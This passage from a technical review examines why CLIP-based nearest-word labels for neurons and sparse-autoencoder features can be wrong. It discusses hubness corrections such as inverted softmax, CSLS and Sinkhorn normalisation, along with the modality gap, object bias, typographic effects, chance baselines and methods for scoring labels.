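At a high temperature, exp(pᵢ/τ) is close to 1 + pᵢ/τ. The average is then 1 + μ/τ, its logarithm is about μ/τ, and L approaches the mean μ. At a low temperature, the largest term outweighs all the others, and L approaches the word's highest score in the bank.

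Between these limits, if the bank is large and the word's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, L is μ + σ²/(2τ) at temperature τ. A word whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 loses 0.004 more than its mean at a temperature of 0.05, and 0.01 more at a temperature of 0.02. Bogolin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.05 in most of their experiments, and Pan and colleagues used 0.02.

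Suppose the bank has three images. Word A scores 0.26, 0.27 and 0.27 on them, and word B scores 0.16, 0.17 and 0.26. A leads by 0.01 on the third image, although A scores almost the same on all three images and B scores much higher on the third than on the other two.

| Amount subtracted | From A | From B | A on image 3 | B on image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.260 |
| Mean (very high τ) | 0.267 | 0.197 | 0.003 | 0.063 |
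| L at τ = 0.05 | 0.267 | 0.218 | 0.003 | 0.042 |
| L at τ = 0.02 | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Maximum (τ near 0) | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

B ranks first after we subtract each word's mean score. Its lead shrinks as the temperature falls, and the words tie in the limit as the temperature approaches zero, because the third image is in the bank and gives each word its highest score.

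CSLS also scores B above A when K is 2, at 0.305 to 0.270. When K is 1, A still scores higher, at 0.270 to 0.260.

Standardisation also puts B first on the third image, by 1.41 to 0.71, but it does the same on the first image, where A's raw score is 0.26 and B's is only 0.16. The standardised scores there are −1.41 for A and −0.82 for B. A's scores hardly vary, so standardisation turns a score only 0.007 below A's mean into a large negative one. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps A first on that image.

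### Hubness and recall before and after

Most of the published tests use a caption to search for images or videos, so the bank consists of captions and the correction changes the scores of the images or videos. The table shows the skewness of the k-occurrence counts, which is high when a few items appear in very many result lists, and the share of searches that rank the right item first. The first search uses a video retrieval model, and the other two use CLIP.

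| Search | Correction | Skewness | Right item first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, MSR-VTT | None | 0.94 | 14.9% |
| | Dynamic inverted softmax | 0.51 | 17.3% |
| Images, MSCOCO | None | 2.71 | 30.3% |
| | Inverted softmax | 0.90 | 35.2% |
| | Dual inverted softmax | 0.42 | 37.9% |
| Images, Flickr30k | None | 2.24 | 58.8% |
| | Inverted softmax | 0.50 | 66.8% |
| | Sinkhorn normalisation | 0.07 | 69.3% |

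The video results come from Bogolin and colleagues, whose dynamic version applies the inverted softmax only to some queries. They also tried a form of centring on the same videos, and it lowered the share from 15.0% to 14.4%.

*Balance Act* (Wang, Jian and Xue, 2023) introduces the dual inverted softmax, which multiplies two inverted softmaxes, one computed on a bank of queries and one on a bank of items like the candidates. In naming, it would penalise a word for being similar to other words as well as to many images. *Balance Act* justifies this with a theorem that an item near the mean of its own modality is also more likely to be a hub for the other modality. As stated, the theorem cannot hold for every pair of items when the two means differ. If the means lie at 0 and 1 on a line, an item at 0.5 is farther from the first mean than one at 0.1, but closer to the second. CLIP's modality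 gap separates the two means, so the gain on MSCOCO supports the method better than the theorem does.

Sinkhorn normalisation, from Pan and colleagues, starts with a table of exp(s/τ) for all queries and candidates. It rescales the rows so that every query has the same total, then the columns so that every candidate has the same total, and repeats this about ten times. The result has the form

exp[ (s + a(query) + b(candidate)) / τ ]

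For any one query, a is constant, so this too amounts to a penalty on each candidate. Unlike with the inverted softmax, a query with high scores for everything doesn't add disproportionately to the penalties.

Lower skewness doesn't guarantee better results, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For CLIP4Clip, a video model built on CLIP, the inverted softmax cut skewness on MSR-VTT from 1.13 to 0.18, but the share of searches that ranked the right video first rose only from 44.1% to 44.2%. The dual version lowered skewness only to 0.57 but raised the share to 45.0%. A more even distribution of labels would likewise be weak evidence that the labels had become more accurate.

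The studies' results also differ for CLIP on Flickr30k. With a bank of training captions, the inverted softmax lowered the share from 59.0% to 57.8% for Wang and colleagues but raised it from 58.8% to 65.1% for Pan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because a few thousand captions were enough for a clear gain on MSR-VTT. A different temperature could also have contributed.

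### When the bank does not match

Bogolin and colleagues used the same MSR-VTT test throughout but changed the source of the 5,000 captions in the bank. MSVD is a similar collection of short videos, and LSMDC contains film clips with descriptions written partly for blind viewers. For the last row, they chose the MSR-VTT training captions that retrieved the fewest different videos. Without any correction, the right video came first in 14.9% of searches.

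| Source of the bank | Globally-corrected | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 15.8% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| MSVD | 15.2% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| LSMDC | 14.8% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| MSR-VTT, few videos retrieved | 14.5% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The inverted softmax gained most with a suitable bank and lost most with an unsuitable one. The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the video collection, so they revealed little about which other videos were hubs. The last row shows that captions from the right dataset can fail in the same way.

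A similar mismatch in naming could turn a right label into a wrong one. Suppose an underwater photograph of a turtle scores 0.28 for "turtle" and 0.25 for "plankton", and the bank contains only street scenes. If the words' mean scores on the street scenes are 0.17 and 0.12, subtracting them leaves 0.11 for "turtle" and 0.13 for "plankton", so "plankton" now ranks first. On a bank of underwater photographs, the means might be 0.21 and 0.23, which would leave "turtle" ahead by 0.07 to 0.02.

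The dynamic inverted softmax limits this damage by correcting only some queries. It lists the candidates that rank first for at least one query in the bank. If the top result for a new query is on the list, it corrects all the scores for that query, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Pan and colleagues object that the list usually contains more than 99% of the candidates, which makes the method almost identical to the ordinary inverted softmax. The rule would be more selective with a large vocabulary. A bank of 5,000 images has at most 5,000 different top words, so at least 15,000 words in a vocabulary of 20,000 would not be on the list.

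Even training captions from the same dataset can be a poor substitute for the test captions. On DiDeMo, another video collection, CLIP4Clip put the right video first in 40.8% of searches. Pan and colleagues raised this to 46.0% with the inverted softmax and 48.0% with Sinkhorn normalisation when they used the test captions as the bank. When they used training captions instead, the figures were 40.7% and 39.6%, both below the uncorrected result.

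Their remedy is dual-bank Sinkhorn normalisation, which adds the training videos to the candidates when computing the penalties. The training captions can then match their own videos instead of spreading their weight over test videos that fit none of them. This raised the share to 41.3%, a small gain compared with the one from using the test captions. The Flickr30k figures for the inverted softmax and Sinkhorn normalisation in the first retrieval table also used the test captions. With a bank of training captions, the dual-bank method reached 67.1% on Flickr30k, compared with 69.3% for Sinkhorn normalisation with the test captions.

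### A penalty for being right often

The corrections also lower the scores of words that are common because they correctly describe many images. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 photographs in a bank show people. "Person" scores 0.26 on those and 0.16 on the rest, so its mean is 0.205. "Mannequin" scores 0.26 on the one photograph that shows a mannequin and 0.14 on the others, so its mean is 0.140.

A new photograph shows a man standing stiffly in a shop. It scores 0.26 for "person" and 0.22 for "mannequin", so the raw scores rank the correct word first.

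| Method | "person" | "mannequin" | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.260 | 0.220 | "person" |
| Minus the mean | 0.055 | 0.080 | "mannequin" |
| CSLS, K = 10 | 0.260 | 0.288 | "mannequin" |
| Minus L at τ = 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.073 | "mannequin" |
| Minus L at τ = 0.005 | 0.004 | −0.005 | "person" |
| Minus the maximum | 0.000 | −0.040 | "person" |

The result depends on how many of the bank's photographs show people. If only 50 of the 1,000 did, the mean for "person" would be 0.165, and "person" would win by 0.095 to 0.080 after the mean is subtracted, even with the same new photograph and the same model.

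Standardisation makes the penalty for common words larger. Suppose that a word has one score on the share π of bank images where it is right and a lower score on all the others. Where it is right, its standardised score is

z = √((1 − π)/π)

whatever the two scores are. This is 1.1 for a concept in 45% of the bank and 31.6 for one in 0.1% of it. Real scores also vary within each group, which reduces both values, but the rare word keeps an advantage.

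A low temperature protects common words because a word's highest score doesn't depend on how many images share it. But each penalty then depends on one or two bank images, so a single odd picture can change it, and a rare word gets a suitable penalty only if the bank contains an example of what it names. A bank for a 20,000-word vocabulary would need such an example for nearly every word. In their retrieval tests, Pan and colleagues found that the inverted softmax worked best at an intermediate temperature, about 0.0175 with the test captions as the bank and 0.015 with a separate one.

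### From captions to single words

Searches for captions are more relevant here than searches for images because, like naming, they rank texts for a fixed image. Pan and colleagues raised the share of MSCOCO images whose top-ranked caption was correct from 50.0% to 57.2% with the inverted softmax and to 60.4% with Sinkhorn normalisation. On Flickr30k, the share rose from 79.3% to 85.3% and 87.9%, respectively. The bank consisted of the test images themselves, so these results reflect favourable conditions.

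Caption retrieval also suits these methods unusually well, because both push each text towards an equal share of the images, and every caption in these datasets belongs to exactly one image. Words in a concept vocabulary apply to very different numbers of images, since "person" is true of far more photographs than "trombone". Pushing them towards equal shares would therefore replace some correct uses of common words with rare words.

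ImageNet class names are closer to a concept vocabulary than captions are. Using a smaller CLIP model, Pan and colleagues raised zero-shot accuracy from 63.3% to 63.5% with the inverted softmax and to 65.6% with Sinkhorn normalisation. These gains are much smaller than those for captions, even though ImageNet's test set has the same number of images in every class and so meets the assumption of equal shares. Bogolin and colleagues had suggested that full sentences may benefit more than single words because they express more complex ideas, which may give the embeddings more effective dimensions and so make hubs more likely.

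Correcting single words is an older idea than these tests. The inverted softmax and CSLS were designed for translating words between languages, and globally-corrected retrieval was introduced partly for labelling images with words the model had no training examples for. The most similar method for neurons is CLIP-Dissect's soft WPMI, which subtracts a word's general probability across a layer.

Applying the newer corrections to an SAE would also require a different kind of bank. A decoder direction can contain more or less of the mean image than a photograph does, so a word's scores on photographs may be a poor baseline for its scores on decoder directions. The SAE's other decoder directions would be a closer match, and they are all available before naming starts. But this bank would penalise a word that fits many features, as soft WPMI does.

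## Which wrong labels have causes other than geometry?

A label can also be wrong because CLIP never learned to match a word with what it describes, because the right word is not in the vocabulary, or because text in an image raises the score of the word it spells. Centring and hubness corrections can't repair these errors, since they mostly adjust a word's scores in the same way for every image. The evidence below comes mainly from classification and from matching images with captions, and none of the studies tested nearest-word labels for neurons or features.

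Whether a fixed adjustment can help a word depends on the word's contrast, which is its average score on images where it applies minus its average score on all other images. Suppose "striped" averages 0.15 on striped things and 0.09 on everything else, but loses to other words because their scores are all 0.10 higher. Adding 0.10 to its scores fixes this. If it averages 0.15 on both groups, its contrast is zero, and any amount we add raises its scores on plain things as much as on striped ones. Offsets and hubs affect a word's overall score level, which a fixed adjustment can change.

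### Captions mention only part of the picture

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, trace both the modality gap and a bias toward objects to incomplete captions. A photograph of a blue vase on a cracked table may have the caption "a vase". The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it matches images to captions best by giving most weight to what captions usually mention, typically the main object. The missing details also limit how close an image can get to its own caption. The model can then lower its loss further only by moving images away from the wrong captions, which in this account pushes the two modalities apart.

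To test this, they generated pictures of handwritten digits that varied in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit and between one and five of these attributes, while the pictures stayed the same. As the captions named more attributes, the gap and the preference for digits shrank, and accuracy rose. When the captions named all five, training closed a gap that had been large at the start.

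Fuller captions also gave a smaller gap when Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on about 9 million web images with real captions, using the whole of each caption, half of it or a quarter of it. They also repeated Fahim and colleagues' experiment with two image encoders. The distance between the means was again 0.06 when the pictures were identical, but 0.27 when one encoder received a random crop half the time. Unequal information therefore had a much larger effect than the contrastive loss alone, though low temperature also contributes to the gap.

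Their measure of object preference compares how much a shared object and a shared attribute each raise the similarity between two images:

½ [ (same object − different object) − (same attribute − different attribute) ]

Each term is an average cosine similarity, and a positive result means objects matter more. Most of the 98 CLIP-style models examined had positive results.

This seems to depend on how often captions mention a thing when it is in the picture, rather than on how common the word is overall. Attribute words outnumber object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images. When the researchers made every digit word and attribute word equally common overall but still named the digit in every caption, the preference for digits was between 0.34 and 0.41. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 when the captions mentioned everything. When every caption instead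 mentioned some other property, such as colour, the preference moved to that property.

If incomplete captions cause both the gap and the preference for objects, a model with a large gap may give poor labels without the gap causing them. Closing the gap after training moves the embeddings, but it can't restore details that the image encoder gave little weight.

A test by Schrodi and colleagues seems to confirm this, although its result was almost guaranteed. They built one text vector for each attribute and object and shifted all of them by the gap vector. In a CLIP model, the average cosine with the matching image vectors rose from 0.39 to 0.86, while accuracy at recognising attributes stayed at 19.7%. Accuracy could hardly have changed, because shifting every text vector equally leaves the order of the words the same. The test does show that a large rise in cosine isn't evidence of better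 labels.

Their comparison of neighbours is more informative. For each class in CIFAR100, they ranked the other classes by similarity, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings. The two rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs, as unrelated rankings would. That is surprisingly high, since animals should be near other animals in both modalities. But to the extent that the neighbours do differ, shifting all of one modality's embeddings together won't make them agree.

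The gap still has its own effects, since some predictions changed when Sharma and Saxena removed its offset. It is also unclear whether reducing object preference would improve labels for attributes. Across the 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object preference and accuracy on attributes, and models that were better at objects tended to be better at attributes too.

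### Object words and descriptions

*SuperCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ranked 992 words by their average CLIP similarity to the MSCOCO images whose captions contain them. "Zebras", "giraffes", "kites" and "hydrant" ranked highest. Of the top 20 words, 16 name things, animals, people or places, and the other four name actions ("surfing", "skateboarding", "brushing" and "petting"). The bottom 20 include "beneath", "lush" and "poses". The first word scored 0.07 higher than the hundredth and 0.21 higher than the last, so a correct word for a quality or a position can score far below a correct word for an object.

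These averages cover only images where the word appears in a caption, so a high rank doesn't show that a word is a hub. They also don't show whether a word scores higher on images it applies to than on others. "Beneath" may score low on all images but still higher where it applies, which a correction could fix, or it may score the same whether or not it applies.

We can learn little from the level alone, as the SuperCLIP model shows. Its training adds a second task, predicting from the image which word pieces occur in the caption, with more weight on rare ones. The difference between the highest and lowest averages fell to 0.14, and "blurry", "inside" and "beside" entered the top 20. "Giraffe", "bird" and "skateboarder" dropped into the bottom 20, yet zero-shot accuracy at recognizing objects in ImageNet rose by 1 to 4 points, depending on the size of the model and its training data.

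Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, kept the image fixed and measured how far the score fell when they changed the text. In one test, they replaced the correct class name with a wrong one ("bird" with "car"). In another, they kept the name but replaced a matching descriptor with an unsuitable one ("a bird with a red beak" with "a bird with blue wheels"). The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

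| Images | Wrong class name | Wrong descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech) | 9.04 | 0.79 |
| Pets | 10.18 | 0.09 |
| Aircraft | 4.16 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Textures | 3.40 | 0.52 |
| Flowers | 7.69 | −0.10 |
| Average | 5.91 | 0.23 |

On the flower photographs, the unsuitable descriptors even scored slightly higher. In a related test on three datasets, average accuracy was 78.2% with class names alone and 24.3% with descriptors alone.

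Part of this difference may come from poor descriptors. A language model wrote them without seeing the images, so some may describe things that a photograph doesn't show. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "red" for strawberries, which is wrong for line drawings. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5% when they removed the class names and kept only the descriptors. They then used training images to choose the five best descriptors for each class from the same list, which raised accuracy to 19.4%. Choosing from a larger list raised it to 23.8%. Better descriptors help, but most of the difference remains.

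Using the whole larger list, with 16 training images per class, raised accuracy to 45.5%. This result is weaker evidence that CLIP's scores reflect the meanings of individual words, because a large set of scores can help classify images whatever the words mean. Gare and colleagues trained a classifier on images' similarities to random strings, and it reached 65.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.1% for real attributes.

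An attribute such as colour can also outweigh the object itself and put the wrong object word first. When Gare and colleagues tested CLIP on 37 classes of fruit, its accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary photographs and 51.3% on images of the same fruit in unusual colours. Its prediction for a yellow aubergine, for instance, shifted towards "lemon". The unusual-colour set also contained drawings and artificially coloured pictures, so colour may not account for the whole drop.

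A label caused by object preference usually fits the pictures but names an object that has the property instead of the property itself, like "zebra" for a neuron that detects stripes. We can distinguish it from a hub by scoring the word on pictures with neither stripes nor zebras, where "zebra" should score low and a hub would still score high. If "striped" scores about the same on pictures with and without stripes, then even if subtracting each word's mean score moves it to the top, the stripes won't be the reason.

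### The right words in the wrong pairs

CLIP often recognises the properties in a scene without matching them to the right objects. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP artificial scenes with two objects and had it choose between two captions, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". Its choices were close to chance. CLIP seems to treat each caption as a "bag of words", which is a list of words without their order or connections.

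The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read an object's attribute from either the image embedding or the text embedding alone. They tested the classifiers on scenes with object-attribute combinations not seen in training. In the table, "with linear map" refers to a repair explained below.

| Scenes | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, with linear map | Attribute read from image | Attribute read from text |
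|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 58% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, varied positions) | 50% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

Random guessing would give 12% or 25% in the last two columns, but a control experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues provides a better baseline. They trained encoders to recognise attributes without connecting them to objects, and the classifiers still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's embeddings score higher, so they evidently contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. In a search task that supports this for images, a linear classifier detected a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects.

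The information exists on both sides but lies in different directions, much like the concepts that Lee and colleagues found in separate image and text features. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore left both encoders unchanged and learned a matrix A for the text embeddings, so that the score becomes

x·(At)

The map was trained on ordinary image-caption pairs, with word-swapped captions added as wrong answers. It also improved accuracy on a benchmark that pairs real photographs with captions whose parts have been swapped, from 62% to 74% when trained on MSCOCO and to 68% when trained on other web captions. It slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects, so it might make some simple labels worse.

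A matrix can make the scores depend on the colours in each picture, which no fixed correction for each caption could do. Suppose the captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" both score 0.30 for a picture of the first scene, and both score 0.30 for a picture of the second. Subtracting 0.10 from the first caption's score and 0.12 from the second's ranks the first caption higher for both pictures, so one picture gets the wrong label.

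This problem therefore appears as a near-tie between two phrases that persists when the objects in the picture swap attributes. A hub phrase would beat the other phrase on both versions of the picture and on unrelated pictures. Single words can't pair attributes with objects, so the problem mainly affects vocabularies with phrases, such as the one Bhalla and colleagues used.

### Unknown words and missing words

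The vocabulary may include a word that the text encoder represents poorly. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes have scientific names, Gare and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of only 3%. Accuracy rose to 7.25% when they replaced each name with visual attributes chosen from a few labelled photographs, even though most of the roughly 600 available attributes were meant for describing people. The labelled photographs also provided information that the names did not, so the gain isn't due entirely to more familiar words.

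A species name that CLIP hasn't learned scores about the same on photographs of that species as on photographs of others, while a common name or a plain description may distinguish them. The unknown name can also be a hub, like the nonsense strings that Deguchi and colleagues found. Subtracting its mean score would then stop it from ranking high on unrelated photographs, but wouldn't make it rank first on photographs of the right species.

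If the right word is missing from the vocabulary, even perfect encoders can't return it. In classification, the choice of words can matter more than how they are weighted. Using the same selection method and 16 images per class, Gare and colleagues reached 18.1% on ImageNet with the language model's descriptors and 45.5% with a larger list of attributes. Weighting the attributes in the larger list by how well they fitted each class added only about 0.3 points.

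When the right word is missing from the vocabulary, related words tend to rank highest, as "prague" and "lisbon" did in place of "bridge" in the experiment by Rao and colleagues. One can test this explanation by adding the suspected word and ranking again. The scores of the old words don't change, but the new word should rank first on the images it describes and low on others. Adding "bridge" would not replace a hub as the top label for pictures of cakes or dogs. If "bridge" doesn't rank first even on pictures of bridges, the vocabulary was not the only problem.

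### Writing inside the picture

CLIP's image encoder also responds to written words, so text in a picture can cause a wrong label. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a cat that CLIP classifies as a goose because the word "Goose" appears over it. Five CLIP models averaged 81.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and between 45.6% and 57.7% on four sets of pictures with misleading writing. The sets contain different pictures, so the writing may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

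An intervention gives better evidence of the cause. Liu and colleagues found that some attention heads, which combine information from different areas of a picture in the image encoder, respond mainly to writing. When they stopped these heads from passing on information from the picture, accuracy rose to between 70.8% and 76.7% on the four sets and fell by only 0.4 points on ordinary photographs. This intervention changes how the encoder processes the image, whereas centring and hubness corrections only change the scores afterwards.

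The simplest check is to cover the writing and rank the words again. "Goose" should then fall in the ranking, while a hub would keep its high score. "Goose" is the wrong word for the animal in the photograph, but it may still be a fair, if partial, description of the original embedding, which the writing moved towards geese.

This can also happen with learned features. Liu and colleagues found features whose most activating images look unrelated but contain similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Someone who looks only for a common object might conclude that such a feature has no clear content, and a method that averages the image embeddings could label it with a hub word. If the feature responds to the writing, covering the writing should lower its activation.

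## How can one test whether a label reflects content?

One way to test a label is to compare the word's score with the scores of meaningless directions, then check the word against evidence that wasn't used to choose it. The comparison can reveal whether luck or the word's high average score could explain the match. Only new evidence, such as a neuron's response to new pictures of what the word names, can show that the word fits the represented content. The chance levels below are calculations. The studies of generated images, scoring methods and attribution are directly about neurons and features. The two controls on wording come from image classification and from a safety score for simulated driving.

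### How well the best word scores by luck

If a word vector points in a random direction in D dimensions, its cosine with a fixed vector averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√D, or 0.044 in 512 dimensions. To derive this, we can scale both vectors to length 1 and rotate the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one. The cosine is then the word vector's first coordinate. The squares of the word vector's D coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/D. Because the cosine averages zero, its standard deviation is the square root of 1/D.

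With this many dimensions, the cosine nearly follows a normal distribution. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, the probability that N independent words all score below c is

Φ(c√D)ᴺ

For 20,000 words, this probability is one half when c√D is 3.98, which gives c = 0.18. The best word therefore typically scores about 0.18 by chance, and above 0.20 about one time in twenty.

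A larger vocabulary raises this level only slowly. With the 98,619 words of *Sparse CLIP*, it would be 0.19. The number of dimensions matters more. In 1,024 dimensions, the best of 20,000 words typically scores only 0.12. Choosing the best examples from many units (neurons or features) also raises the level. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one that best matches its label would score about 0.25.

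Real words are not independent, however. Near-synonyms tend to get similar scores, which lowers the best score expected by chance. If 20,000 words behaved like 2,000 independent ones, the best would score about 0.15. Embeddings also vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the best score by a larger amount. Let λᵢ be the share of the variation along principal direction i. If the words and the vectors to be named both vary in this way around zero, the variance of their cosine is about Σλᵢ² instead of 1/D. If all the variation were spread evenly over 100 directions, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and the best of 20,000 words would score just under 0.4.

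A shared mean also changes the score expected by chance. In the CLIP model that Liang and colleagues measured, an unrelated image and caption have an average cosine of about 0.15, and a typical text lies about 0.70 from the text mean. If texts differed from that mean in random directions, their scores for one image would vary around 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.70 × 0.044, or 0.031. The best of 20,000 texts would then score about 0.27 even if none were related to the image. Deguchi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.30 between images and their human captions. So a best score of 0.27 could be due to chance for an image embedding, even though it would be well above chance for a random direction.

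### Comparing a label with measured chance

These calculations rest on simplified assumptions, so it is better to measure chance on the actual vocabulary and data:

1. Score every word against the mean image embedding m. A label near the top of this list would score highly for most images.
2. Create 1,000 random directions with the same mean and covariance as the data. For n image embeddings xᵢ, draw a standard normal number gᵢ for each, compute r = m + (1/√n) Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − m), and rescale r to length 1. To test a decoder direction, use the SAE's other decoder directions instead of images.
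3. Name each random direction, and record the winning word, its score and its lead over the next word. If k of the 1,000 directions match or exceed the label's score, the probability of doing so by chance is about (k + 1)/1,001. Leave out near-synonyms when measuring the lead, because "bleu" would otherwise count against a correct "blue".
4. Count how many other units get the same word, and check whether their top images share what it names. Hubs get high counts, but so do correct names for common things.
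5. Change the template, the vocabulary and the encoder, and name the unit again.

One can test the effect of the template by comparing the results for "harbour" and "a photo of a harbour", and the effect of the vocabulary by removing the top-ranked word. If "quay" and "marina" come next, the label has some support from its neighbours, whereas a list of unrelated words suggests that it lacks that support. A decoder direction has no meaning in another model's space, so to test a different encoder, one can pass the unit's top images through it and rank the words there.

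A label that passes all five steps is unlikely to have scored well by luck, but it can still be wrong. For example, the label "zebra" would probably pass when applied to a stripe detector, because the label's score depends on the stripes.

Tests with people need a measured chance level too. In a common test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range. Participants should have done no better than guessing, but they chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for one network and 53.6% for another. They could apparently rule out one image by working out what the unit did not respond to. The networks' published scores were 83% and 80%, but subtracting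 the measured chance levels reversed their order.

### An illustrative case

Suppose that a feature in a 512-dimensional CLIP model gets the label "postcard", with "harbour" in second place. All the numbers are made up.

| Check | "postcard" | "harbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for this feature | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Mean score over images | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Score minus mean score | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random directions with this label (of 1,000) | 38 | 0 |
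| Other features with this label (of 8,191) | 61 | 2 |
| Rank with "a photo of a" | 4 | 1 |
| Rank with another encoder, using the top images | 900 | 2 |

The best word scores at least 0.29 for 210 of the 1,000 random directions, so the feature's top score is unremarkable. If all words were equally likely to be the top match, each would be the top match for an average of 0.05 directions, but "postcard" is the top match for 38. The top images of the 61 other features have nothing in common. We should therefore reject the label "postcard".

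"Harbour" looks better, but we noticed it only after trying several rankings, so it needs its own comparison with random directions. After we subtract each word's mean score, the best word reaches 0.14 for 20 of the 1,000 random directions, a probability of about 0.02. The top images might still share boats or water rather than harbours. We could test this by recording the feature's activation on new photographs of harbours, boats on the open sea and waterfronts without boats. If the feature responds as strongly to boats at sea as to harbours, "boat" is the better name.

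### Generating pictures of the label

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, automate the search for new pictures. They give the label to a text-to-image model, pass the generated images through the network that contains the neuron, and compare the activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. They use two scores, the AUC (how often a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does) and the mean activation difference (MAD), which is

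(average on generated images − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images

If a word was chosen as the label only because it has a high mean score, pictures of what it describes should not activate the neuron strongly. For example, pictures of a calendar would not activate a dog neuron, no matter how high the CLIP score for "Tuesday" is.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers, generating 50 images per class. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the true class names, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 with randomly chosen names. The generated images activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same classes did, but the ranges overlapped widely.

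They then scored labels for 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The table gives the range of average scores across the networks for CLIP-Dissect, for MILAN, which writes free descriptions, and for INVERT, which chooses among a dataset's labels.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 to 0.65 | −0.08 to 1.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 to 0.95 | 1.29 to 4.98 |
| INVERT | 0.73 to 0.96 | 1.67 to 4.62 |

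INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by that measure. CLIP-Dissect does not choose labels this way, so its results are good evidence that most of its labels in this layer are related to what the neurons respond to. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers. MILAN's low scores may come partly from the image generator, which cannot easily draw descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing".

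A label can score high and still be incomplete. Generated images of zebras would strongly activate a neuron that detects stripes, so "zebra" would get a high AUC and MAD even though the neuron also responds to striped shirts.

### Scores that miss a wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scoring methods for weaknesses of this kind, using real neurons from vision and language models and simulated ones. One test doubles a correct concept's coverage, and another removes half of the concept's positive labels at random to imitate a name that is too specific. A scoring method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. Only five methods pass: correlation, cosine, F1, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

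The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Scoring method | Half the labels removed | Coverage doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Both of CoSy's scores miss labels that are too specific, mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 100 pictures of bridges and 0 on 9,900 other pictures. If a label covers only 50 of the bridges instead of all 100, the neuron's average activation on the covered pictures is still 1. Its average on the remaining pictures rises from 0 to 50/9,950, or about 0.005, so the plain difference between the averages falls only from 1 to 0.995. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because it divides the number of pictures that are both active and covered by the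 number that are either.

Asking people whether a word fits the top images has the opposite weakness. It measures only recall, so a name that is too general passes. Rao and colleagues' user study of SAE names has the same limitation. One remedy in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* is to combine generated images, which test precision, with ordinary images, which test recall.

Another remedy is to have a model judge whether the concept appears in each image, including the control images. Correlation would then be a good score. On neurons with known concepts, correlation separated right from wrong explanations better than any other method. It averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for MAD. But if CLIP supplies the judgements, its errors affect the test again.

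### What a feature contributes to the output

A feature can match a word closely and still have little influence on how well an image matches it. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, measure this influence for SAE features in CLIP's image encoder. Let y be the cosine between an image and a text. The contribution of feature j is the amount by which y falls when the feature's activation zⱼ is set to zero, and they approximate it by

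Rⱼ ≈ zⱼ × ∂y/∂zⱼ

Without the normalisation step inside the encoder, this is

Rⱼ ≈ (zⱼ‖dⱼ‖ / ‖x‖) × [ cos(dⱼ, t) − y cos(dⱼ, x) ]

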